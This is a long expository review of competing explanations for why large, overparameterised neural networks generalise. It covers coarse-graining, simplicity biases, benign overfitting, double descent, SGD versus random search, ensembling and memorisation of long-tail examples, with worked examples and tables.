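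Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, add that the analogy with renormalisation "does not suffice to explain how deep neural networks learn". Learning adjusts the connection strengths to suit the data, whereas in renormalisation they are fixed by the need to preserve large-scale behaviour. They also measured how far the distribution of activity in each layer differs from that in the first. The difference grew with depth and then levelled off, as it did over successive rounds of renormalisation in a magnet. But their networks were untrained, with random weights, so losing detail from layer to layer is not in itself a sign of abstraction.

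Renormalisation also requires someone to choose what to predict. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* gives the example of a person about to touch a hot liquid. Whether she burns her finger depends almost entirely on the temperature, so she can ignore the positions of the individual particles. Those positions might matter for a different question. Physicists usually want to predict large-scale properties, so averaging over neighbours works well. But the features that identify a cat or the meaning of a sentence are often not large-scale in this sense.

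Most importantly, the analogy is about depth, while much of the evidence on overparameterisation comes from making networks wider. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a flow in which successive layers average out fine-grained features until a coarse representation remains at the output. But *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) notes that infinitely wide networks behave as if they were not deep. In that limit, extra width would remove the layer-by-layer process the analogy relies on. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues aim to use renormalisation to study what networks have learned. They treat width as a setting that influences which features a network learns, not as a direction along which it coarse-grains. They don't claim that networks are strictly renormalisable, and they point out that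 networks have no obvious equivalent of physical distance.

### What Krakauer and colleagues argue

Krakauer and colleagues support something close to premise 4. They hold that coarse-grained variables "can give rise to robust generalization" by turning a detailed description into a more abstract one. One of their examples is the brain's spatial maps, which people and animals also use to process non-spatial information.

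However, Krakauer and colleagues do not think that double descent shows this happening. Linear regression also produces double descent, and it has no hidden layers in which to form new features. They attribute the curve to how the model's complexity is measured or penalised on each side of the interpolation threshold, and to how well the training samples cover the ways the test data vary.

Krakauer and colleagues make one exception, for work by Guth and Ménard that was still in preparation in 2025, which they accept as evidence of a real internal reorganisation. In a convolutional network, the covariance spectrum of the learned weights, which shows how much they vary in each direction, switched from an exponential decline to a power law at the peak in test error. It is less clear that the new features were coarser, since a power law generally leaves more directions with a noticeable share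 of the variation.

Krakauer and colleagues also called the evidence for emergent abilities in language models provocative but incomplete. Their best example of coarse-graining is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network used it to choose its moves.

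One of their arguments challenges the step from premise 2 to premise 3. With enough training, a system could develop an internal variable for every external one, and more capacity makes this easier. The system would then perform well without producing or needing a coarse-grained model.

### Which details to discard

In *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) worked out exactly when discarding information helps in a simple model. The target is a weighted sum of many independent features, plus noise. The researchers remove some features from all the data before fitting a linear model by ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights.

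The table applies their formula to a case with 1.5 features per training example, a signal four times as strong as the noise, and true weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every row uses the best penalty strength. The error is the average squared distance from the noise-free target, in units of the noise variance, so a model that ignored every feature would score 4.

| Features kept | Share of signal kept | Error |
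|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.17 |
| Stronger half | 87.5% | 1.82 |
| Random half | 50% | 3.23 |
| Weaker half | 12.5% | 3.94 |

Removing the weaker half of the features lowers the error, even though it destroys some information about the target. Those features carry only an eighth of the signal, but the model has to estimate a weight for each from noisy data, and the mistakes in these estimates add more error than the signal removes. Removing the stronger half leaves a model that predicts barely better than no model at all.

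The benefit remains when the best penalty removes the peak at the interpolation threshold, so it is not a side effect of double descent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that data augmentation works similarly, by encouraging a network to ignore details that matter little for the label.

This gives premise 4 a clear condition: coarse-graining helps when it keeps the right variables. But the model offers less support for the role of spare capacity. Each feature has one weight, so removing half of them cuts the parameters from 1.5 per example to 0.75. The best model in the table is therefore underparameterised. The researchers also chose which features to remove by looking at the true weights, which a network in training cannot do. Penalising large weights did not make up for this knowledge, since the full model still had a higher error at the best penalty strength. A deep network can form new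 features and might do better, but this model doesn't test that.

### From permission to cause

Spare capacity lets a network learn coarse features, but it also lets the network memorise its training data, as happened in the random-label experiments. Spare capacity alone therefore does not cause coarse-graining. Gradient noise and weight penalties could push a network towards coarser features, but they act on small networks too. To explain why larger networks generalise better, we would also need a reason why these pressures work better with more capacity.

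The lottery ticket hypothesis suggests one possible reason. It holds that a large network with random initial weights contains small subnetworks that happen to suit the task. If each random feature has a one in a thousand chance of being a useful coarse one, a network with 100 features has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a network with 5,000 has a 99% chance. Training could then strengthen an existing feature instead of building one. But a larger network also starts with more features that fit the training set by accident, and the extra capacity doesn't help training select the useful ones.

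## The case that training selects simple functions, whatever the features

The main rival explanation does not require coarse features. Past the interpolation threshold, each added parameter enlarges the set of exact fits, which Huang and Deng describe as typically growing into a connected region of many dimensions. If the architecture or the training favours simple functions, selecting from this larger set could improve a larger network's predictions even if its hidden layers discard no more detail than a small network's do.

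Supporters of this view disagree about what counts as simple, and about whether the preference comes from the architecture or from the training method.

### The smallest exact fit

Linear regression is the clearest case. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with features (3, 1) and target 3. Every pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 3 fits it. Moving the weights in the direction (−1, 3) doesn't change the prediction for this example, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Any exact fit is a multiple of (3, 1) plus a multiple of (−1, 3). The second part doesn't affect the fit and, because the two directions are perpendicular, only increases the norm. The minimum-norm solution is therefore c × (3, 1). Fitting the target requires 10c = 3, so the weights are (0.9, 0.3).

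The same argument works for n examples. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and y lists the targets, the minimum-norm solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the training error. If the weights start at zero, it finds this solution without any penalty on large weights. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so they never gain a component in the direction (−1, 3). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) describes this convergence as well known. If the weights start at (0, 1) instead, gradient descent ends at (0.6, 1.2), which also fits the training data exactly.

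The first feature gets three times the weight of the second only because its value is three times as large. If the target always equals the first feature, the correct weights are (1, 0), and their squared distance from the learned weights (0.9, 0.3) is 0.1. If the target is always three times the second feature, which fits the training example equally well, the correct weights are (0, 3) and the squared distance is 8.1. The bias towards small weights therefore helps when the features with the largest values are also the predictive ones, and hurts otherwise.

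Adding features can reduce the smallest total of squared weights that fits the data exactly. With only the first feature, the total is 1. With both, it is 0.9, and a third feature with value 1 would bring it down to 0.82. An extra feature can never raise the minimum, because the model could always give it a weight of zero. Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent in roughly this way, arguing that larger models have access to simpler exact fits.

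But a smaller norm doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and which weights count as smallest depends on the norm. Minimising the sum of their absolute values instead of the sum of their squares would give (1, 0) in the example above. For some norms, the harm from fitting noise can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*.

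### When fitting noise does no harm

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly while the noise has almost no effect on new predictions. They called this benign overfitting.

Their conditions depend on how much the inputs vary in each independent direction. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be these variances, from largest to smallest. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after setting aside the k strongest:

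r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both quantities equal the number of directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant multiple of the number of examples, n. For label noise with variance σ², the extra error from fitting it is, up to constant factors,

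σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual error from estimating weights in the k* strongest directions. The second is the error from storing noise in the weak directions. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the model will distort the signal.

For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples whose inputs vary in 10 strong directions, each with variance 1, and 100,000 weak ones, each with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10 and R_{k*} is 100,000, so the two terms are 0.01 each. Fitting the noise exactly adds only about 2% of the noise variance to the error, again up to constant factors. With 1,000 weak directions instead of 100,000, no k meets the condition, and the extra error remains a sizeable fraction of the noise variance even if the training set and the number of directions grow in proportion.

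The model can store label noise in the weak features because there are so many of them. It fits the noise in one label by putting a small weight on each of thousands of weak features. A new input has a different, unrelated pattern of weak features, so the contributions of these weights to its prediction mostly cancel out.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that overparameterisation is essential for benign overfitting, because the unimportant directions must far outnumber the examples. But benign overfitting uses this spare capacity in a way that is close to the opposite of coarse-graining. The model keeps the irrelevant detail and uses it to tell its training examples apart, while its predictions rely on a few strong directions.

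The conditions for benign overfitting can be very demanding. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, with the k-th variance equal to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Benign overfitting occurs much more widely when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The theorem doesn't directly cover deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models, but they violate the theorem's assumption that the inputs are built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues left the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

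### Most weight settings compute simple functions

Small weights are one notion of simplicity, but a deep network can also be biased towards functions with short descriptions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias before any training. They built a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

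If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, the fitted curve gave the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, and the probabilities spanned an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a file-compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs a great deal. This agrees with a general bound for maps of this kind,

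P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability of function f, K(f) is its approximate description length in bits, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on the function.

A learner needs a strong preference for simple functions because complicated ones vastly outnumber them. In the four-bit world, 256 functions fit the eight training examples. Suppose the correct rule, reading the first bit, takes 4 bits to describe and each of the other 255 functions takes 12. A learner that picks among them at random finds the rule 0.4% of the time. If it instead picks each function with probability proportional to 2^(−K/2), where K is the function's description length in bits, it finds the rule only 6% of the time. With probability proportional to 2^(−K), it finds the rule half the time.

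Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the preference for simple functions to bound the error on new examples. The bound depends on the probability that random weights would fit the whole training set. With 1,000 examples and yes/no labels, a learner with no preference has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound at 95% confidence is about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the probability were 2⁻²⁰⁰, the bound would be about 14%. The bound assumes that training picks among the functions that fit the training set exactly, in proportion to their probability under random weights.

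Researchers had not been able to change networks' preference for simple functions much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. To address this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the preference without changing the size of the network. They increased the spread of the initial random weights from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks with an S-shaped activation function. With the wider spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complicated functions.

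They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias towards simple functions made far more errors. On very complicated targets, both did badly because a bias towards simple functions doesn't help there. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also did worse as the spread increased.

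This is strong evidence that a preference for simplicity matters, because the number of parameters stayed fixed. Changing the initial weights also affects how training proceeds, but Mingard and colleagues could predict most of the difference without simulating training, by combining each function's probability under random weights with the training data.

The account predicts very little about the effect of size, though. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that once a network can represent nearly every function, adding parameters should barely change the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues likewise concluded that size is not an important reason why large networks generalise at all, although width may affect how well they generalise. A preference for simple functions can therefore explain why a network with a million spare parameters doesn't overfit badly, but not why one with ten million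 does better.

Simple functions also need not be predictive. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work only in the training context. In the four-bit world, reading the second bit is as simple as reading the first, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out reading the second.

### Effective dimension

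Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a measure of complexity for an individual trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain the measure by the volume of good weight settings around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters it equals d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

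For example, the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ have the same two weights but different values of λ. For the first, λ is 1, and making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the good region by a factor of 10,000. For the second, λ is only 1/4, and the region shrinks by a factor of 10. The second loss leaves much more freedom to change the weights because it stays at zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other.

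A Bayesian learner automatically trades fit against λ. With n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the training loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is lower by 50. With 1,000 examples, the worse fit costs 10 and the lower λ saves about 345, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 examples, the cost is 1,000 and the saving about 576, so the better fit wins. The preferred complexity therefore grows with the data, and the raw number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula.

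Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate λ by randomly perturbing a trained network's weights and measuring how much its loss rises. For deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely matched the known values. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even though training loss had reached zero in most runs.

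This links lower complexity to better predictions, but Lau and colleagues changed the training settings, not the width of the network. They also had no true values to check the ResNet18 estimates against. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact values for deep linear networks and a few other families, and derives upper limits for a broader class. λ is only an exponent, so it doesn't give the volume of a region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself, so that researchers can compare it between networks that generalise better and worse.

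A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the network's outputs almost the same. The network then has a short description, but its hidden layers could still keep every input distinct, so λ measures compression of the parameters, not of the inputs.

### Architecture or optimiser?

Both volume-based accounts suggest that a network found by random search would generalise about as well as one found by training. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps based on random batches of examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the probability that SGD arrives at each function with the probability that random weights that fit the training set would produce it. The two probabilities correlated closely, and the paper concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the preference for simple functions.

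Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested whether this also holds for the benefit of network size. They repeatedly drew random weights, kept only the networks that fitted every training example, and compared them with networks trained by SGD. The method is extremely slow, so they used two-class problems, such as telling the digits 0 and 7 apart, with at most a few dozen training examples.

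Chiang and colleagues used the same method in 2023 and concluded that the architecture mattered most. With their unusual starting weights, SGD scored 83.6% on new digits and random search 82.8%. But these weights were so large that the loss was already tiny once the network fitted the data, so SGD almost stopped learning. When Peleg and Hein switched to standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while random search stayed about the same. They also started SGD from networks that random search had found. These networks already fitted every example, but SGD still improved almost all of them.

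Peleg and Hein then varied the width of the networks. Wider networks predicted better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, across three architectures, when trained by SGD, but not when found by random search, apart from a slight improvement in one case. The chance that random weights would fit the data also stayed the same. So in these experiments, the benefit of width came from SGD. Peleg and Hein also estimated that the wider networks had larger margins, meaning that their decision boundaries lay further from the examples.

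Adding layers, by contrast, made random search worse and SGD either worse or no better. Because both methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to very small training sets, because deep networks often do well with more data.

These results fit the simplicity-prior account better than they might seem to. Random search reached about 83% accuracy from only 16 examples, where guessing would get about half right, so the architecture supplies a useful preference, but this preference doesn't get stronger with width. It is still unclear what SGD does differently in a wide network. It could be finding smoother functions of much the same features or forming better features, and a larger margin is compatible with either.

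Peleg and Hein also found that even the narrowest network had weights that predicted well. Training on 400 examples produced such weights, but with a few examples SGD didn't find them. They asked whether large networks are necessary, or only compensate for the limits of current training methods.

### Averaging

Averaging can reduce error without giving a model new features, because it removes the variance and leaves the bias. In the earlier example, where networks predict 8 or 14 and the correct value is 10, averaging cuts the squared error from 10 to 1. A single wide network may do some of this averaging internally, since its output is the sum of many small contributions, but the clearest tests average the predictions of separate networks.

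In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Jiaxuan Cheng and Addison Spiegel used this to investigate the peak in test error. They trained convolutional networks of 13 widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random. At each width, they trained eight networks with SGD and ran eight chains of a sampling method, which adds carefully scaled noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings. They averaged the predicted probabilities over ten settings from each chain. The individual SGD networks showed the usual peak near the interpolation threshold, while the average of the sampled networks showed no pronounced peak.

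They repeated the experiment with every label replaced at random. No network can then predict the labels of new images, so the best strategy is to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. They measured the loss in nats, as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label, so this strategy scores ln 10, or 2.303. At one width near the threshold, the SGD networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats and the sampled ensemble had a loss of 2.303. A loss of 8.659 corresponds to giving the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The individual networks were confidently wrong in different ways, so averaging their predictions removed the confidence.

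The random-label result is a problem for any attempt to infer coarse-graining from how loss changes with width. The SGD networks' loss peaked and then fell as width increased, even though the images held no information about the labels. No feature could have been predictive, so the wider networks can't have lowered their loss by finding predictive features. Expected accuracy on such labels is 10% at every width, so the loss fell because the wider networks made less confident mistakes.

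However, the two methods differ in more than averaging. The sampling method also favours certain weights and, unlike SGD, doesn't push each network to fit every noisy label. A simpler test averaged networks trained with ordinary SGD. With 20% random labels, the error of an average of 32 or 64 networks fell steadily as width increased. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but didn't remove it. Averaging therefore explains much of the peak, but the sampling method or the size of the ensemble may also matter. Cheng and Spiegel don't claim that the gap between a single network and the average dominates in every setting.

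### What the horizontal axis measures

Part of the second descent may come from how researchers plot it. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), re-examined the cases that don't involve neural networks. Like Shah, they noticed that Belkin and colleagues' decision-tree experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees. They varied each separately on 10,000 MNIST digits. Adding leaves with a fixed number of trees gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the error. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from leaves to trees, so they could move or remove it by switching earlier.

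Linear regression has such a switch too, even though every new parameter is one more feature. Curth and colleagues showed that adding a feature has a different effect on each side of the threshold. With n training examples and fewer than n features, each new feature adds a dimension that the model fits to the labels. With more than n features, the minimum-norm solution is exactly equivalent to finding n combinations of the features without using the labels, then fitting one weight to each combination. Further features improve these combinations, but the model still fits only n weights. By switching between the two ways of adding features, Curth and colleagues produced peaks wherever they liked, including several in the same curve.

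The first step resembles coarse-graining because it reduces a large number of features to n combinations, but these are still enough to tell every training example apart, so the model needn't merge any of them. The first step also selects combinations by how much they vary, not by whether they predict the target. Curth and colleagues cite the statistician John Tukey's remark that the combinations that vary most should matter most for prediction unless nature is "downright mean". In the (3, 1) example, the combination that varies most is not the one that matters most for prediction.

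Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number, based on how each prediction weights the training labels. Averaging ten labels, for example, uses fewer effective parameters than copying one. This number did not increase past the interpolation threshold, and when they plotted error against it, the curves had roughly the traditional U shape.

Error can also be plotted against the size of the weights, measured by their norm. In Shah's small regression example, the squared weights add up to 9 at the threshold and 0.9 with one fewer training example. The norm and the error peak together, so the model with the highest error appears at the far end of the plot instead of in the middle. For models with random fixed features, the theoretical curve of error against norm shows no double descent.

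Adding parameters past the threshold often still improves predictions, however the results are plotted. When they are plotted against effective complexity instead of parameter count, the question becomes why effective complexity stays level or falls as parameters are added. In linear regression, the minimum-norm rule explains this. Curth and colleagues' analysis covers trees and regression, and leaves the question open for deep networks.

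### Double descent with fixed features

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, derived the whole curve for about the simplest model that has one. The model is a linear regression with d independent features of equal strength and N noisy examples. Let α = d/N be the number of weights per example, D the noise variance and r the strength of the signal. If gradient descent starts from zero and runs for long enough with no penalty, the test error for very large d and N is

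D/(1 − α) when α is below 1

r(α − 1)/α + Dα/(α − 1) when α is above 1

At α = 1 the error is infinite. The table applies these formulas to a signal four times as strong as the noise, with D = 1. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 5.

| Weights per example | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 |
| 1.1 | 11.36 |
| 1.5 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 4.71 |

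The error above the threshold has two sources. The noise term falls as α grows, because the model can fit the noise with smaller weights. The signal term rises, because N examples determine the correct weights in only N of the d directions. After its low point at two weights per example, the error rises again towards 5, so the largest models are barely better than predicting zero. In this case the second descent is mostly a recovery from the peak. Each successive row spreads the same total signal over more features, which differs from enlarging a network on a fixed task.

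Li and Goldenfeld describe the threshold as a phase transition, like the one at which a metal becomes superconducting. Below the threshold, training eventually erases any disturbance to the weights, but above it a fraction (α − 1)/α of the disturbance remains forever, because the data don't constrain every direction in weight space. They argue that this persistence limits the fitting of noise. It also preserves any randomness in the starting weights, which adds to the error. With two weights per example and starting weights of variance 1, this would raise the error in the table from 4 to 4.5.

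Without a penalty on the weights, the randomness of the training batches did not change the final error in this model and only slowed training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed networks' compression of their inputs to this noise, but double descent does not depend on it here. Li and Goldenfeld expect similar transitions in other architectures, but they derived this one only for linear regression.

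As Krakauer and colleagues pointed out, linear regression has no hidden layer in which to form new features. Belkin and colleagues' random-feature networks had a hidden layer, but training never changed it. A double-descent curve by itself is therefore not evidence of coarse-graining. It isn't evidence against coarse-graining either, because a deep network could follow the same curve while also reorganising its features.

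### What fixed features leave out

Defenders of the coarse-graining view can reply that these models reproduce the shape of the curve but not everything that makes deep networks useful. Mingard and colleagues largely agree. They expect feature learning (changes to the hidden layers during training) to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simple functions. The rigorous accounts of double descent that Huang and Deng review are also for linear, random-feature and similar models.

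A small example shows how much a model could gain by learning a feature. Each input is a list of 100 random bits, and the target is whether two particular bits agree. No weighted sum of the individual bits can predict this. A model with fixed features could include one feature for each of the 4,950 pairs, recording whether the two bits agree. With 495 noise-free examples, the minimum-norm solution fits them all, but on average it gives the correct pair only a tenth of its true weight and spreads the rest of the fit over thousands of irrelevant pairs. Its squared error on new inputs is about 90% of what it would be if every weight were zero.

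A learner that could look for a single relevant pair would need far less data. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong pair still fits is below 0.5%. The learner could then reduce the 100 bits to a single bit that records whether the two relevant bits agree. This is coarse-graining into a predictive feature, and selecting the smallest weights on fixed features doesn't achieve it. But the learner has to find the pair first, and needing less data would explain the benefit of size only if wider networks were better at finding it.

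## The case that large networks interpolate between densely sampled examples

A learner that looks for the one relevant pair of bits needs only about 20 examples. But large networks often train on millions, and with that much data they might not need to find such a rule. On this view, a large network uses its capacity to fit its training examples closely and predicts a new case from similar ones among them.

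### Direct fit and ideal fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that large artificial networks and brains both interpolate between densely sampled examples. They contrast an ideal-fit model, which captures the rule behind the data with a few parameters and so can predict cases far from any example, with a direct-fit model. A direct-fit model has a very large number of parameters and follows the data closely, with enough regularisation to stop it from swinging wildly between examples. It predicts well inside the region its training examples span (the "interpolation zone") and badly outside it. "Interpolation" here means predicting between examples, not fitting every one exactly.

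To demonstrate this, they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted as well as the true sine function on new inputs in this range, but failed on inputs further out, up to 15 in either direction. They also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second. It could continue new waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

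A sine wave repeats, so the natural coarse feature is the position within the cycle, which merges inputs that are a whole number of cycles apart. A network that had learned this feature would have kept predicting correctly outside the training range. This network had 18 weights per example and still didn't learn it, so spare capacity was not enough. However, the training data covered only a short stretch of the wave, which the network could fit without merging any inputs.

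Hasson and colleagues think the real world rarely follows one simple rule. In another test, the data followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5, and an arbitrary curve beyond that. The same network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, fitted all of the data, which the sine formula could not do. So a model that can't extrapolate may rarely need to if its training data cover a wide enough range.

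Fitting the training examples doesn't determine what a network predicts between them. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on the same random labels from different starting weights, and the networks made different predictions on new images, whereas networks that generalise make similar predictions. If a network simply copied the label of the training image with the most similar pixels, the random-label networks would have agreed too. Hasson and colleagues accept that close fitting works only under certain conditions, including that the world is structured and is sampled densely and widely.

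### How dense can sampling be?

One of Hasson and colleagues' main examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, and it also recognised people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if trained only on Western ones.

But 200 million images are a sparse sample of the space of possible images. Each image consists of 145,200 numbers. Even if each number could only be high or low, 200 million images would be too few to cover all the combinations of 28 of them. Real faces probably vary in far fewer ways than pixels do, as defenders of direct fit can reply, but then the network has to learn which variations matter before nearby examples are of any use.

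FaceNet coarse-grains images of faces. It reduces each image to 128 numbers, which are similar for all images of one person, whatever the lighting or angle. Hasson and colleagues themselves describe this as compression, but they reject the idea that the network learns simple rules that hold beyond its data. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a later defence of direct fit, a network with enough data should also form internal states that approximate the objects behind the images. Direct fit therefore conflicts with coarse-graining less than it first appears to, at least when data are plentiful.

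### Why a single example can be worth memorising

The conflict is greater where data are scarce. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. A few kinds are common, but a long tail of rare ones can make up a large share of the data.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples with yes/no labels. The possible inputs include 100 uncommon kinds, each making up one case in a thousand, and 10,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. The learner can't work out the label of any of these kinds from the others. On average, about 37 uncommon kinds and 10 very rare kinds will appear exactly once in the training set.

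The learner has one example of each of the 47 kinds, so it can't tell the 37 uncommon kinds from the 10 freak ones. If it memorises all 47 labels, it will classify new cases of the uncommon kinds correctly. These make up 3.7% of new cases, and guessing would have got half of them right, so accuracy rises by about 1.8 percentage points. Memorising the freak kinds adds almost nothing, but a learner that didn't memorise single examples would lose the whole gain.

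Feldman proved a general version. A learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ for each example that appears once and that the learner fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.0008 in the example above.

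Feldman also worked out a more realistic case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy when there are ten classes. The loss is this large only because many kinds have a frequency of around one in 50,000. If every kind were either common or extremely rare, memorising single examples would hardly matter.

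Work on benign overfitting showed that fitting noise can be harmless. Feldman points out that methods that don't fit the data exactly can do as well in those settings, so the harmlessness of fitting noise doesn't explain why the most accurate networks fit all their training data. Feldman's long-tail argument offers a reason, and it also applies to some mislabelled examples, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

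This contradicts the coarse-graining view, because the network uses its extra capacity to keep the details that single out an example. But the theorem assumes that the learner can't infer the label of a rare kind from the rest of the data. A network with a good coarse feature for birds might recognise a rare species without having seen an example of it. Each such feature would leave fewer kinds to memorise, and the theorem would apply only to those.

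### Removing the memorised examples

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images. They measured how strongly a network memorises an image as the probability that it labels the image correctly when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when the image is left out. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't.

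About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images chosen at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that the random images matter less because most of them are easy and therefore redundant.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network.

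| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the memorised images gave almost no help on test images other than those they were paired with. Of these 888, 774 depended strongly on only one training image. The long-tail theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the network was using the memorised images to improve broad features.

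Some of the effect comes from flaws in CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were similar images from different sources. On MNIST, whose digits vary much less, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs.

Another of their results complicates attempts to detect coarse-graining. They took the hidden layers of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The hidden layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. A network can therefore merge an odd-looking image with its class because it has memorised that image,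 much like the map that stored training labels in the four-bit world.

### Suppressing memorisation instead

Removing an image removes everything the network could have learned from it, not only the memory of its label. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept the images but suppressed the memory. They gave every training image an extra random label and trained an extra output layer to predict that label from the network's last hidden layer. The extra layer can succeed only if the hidden layer still distinguishes individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, out of 100,000 possible labels.

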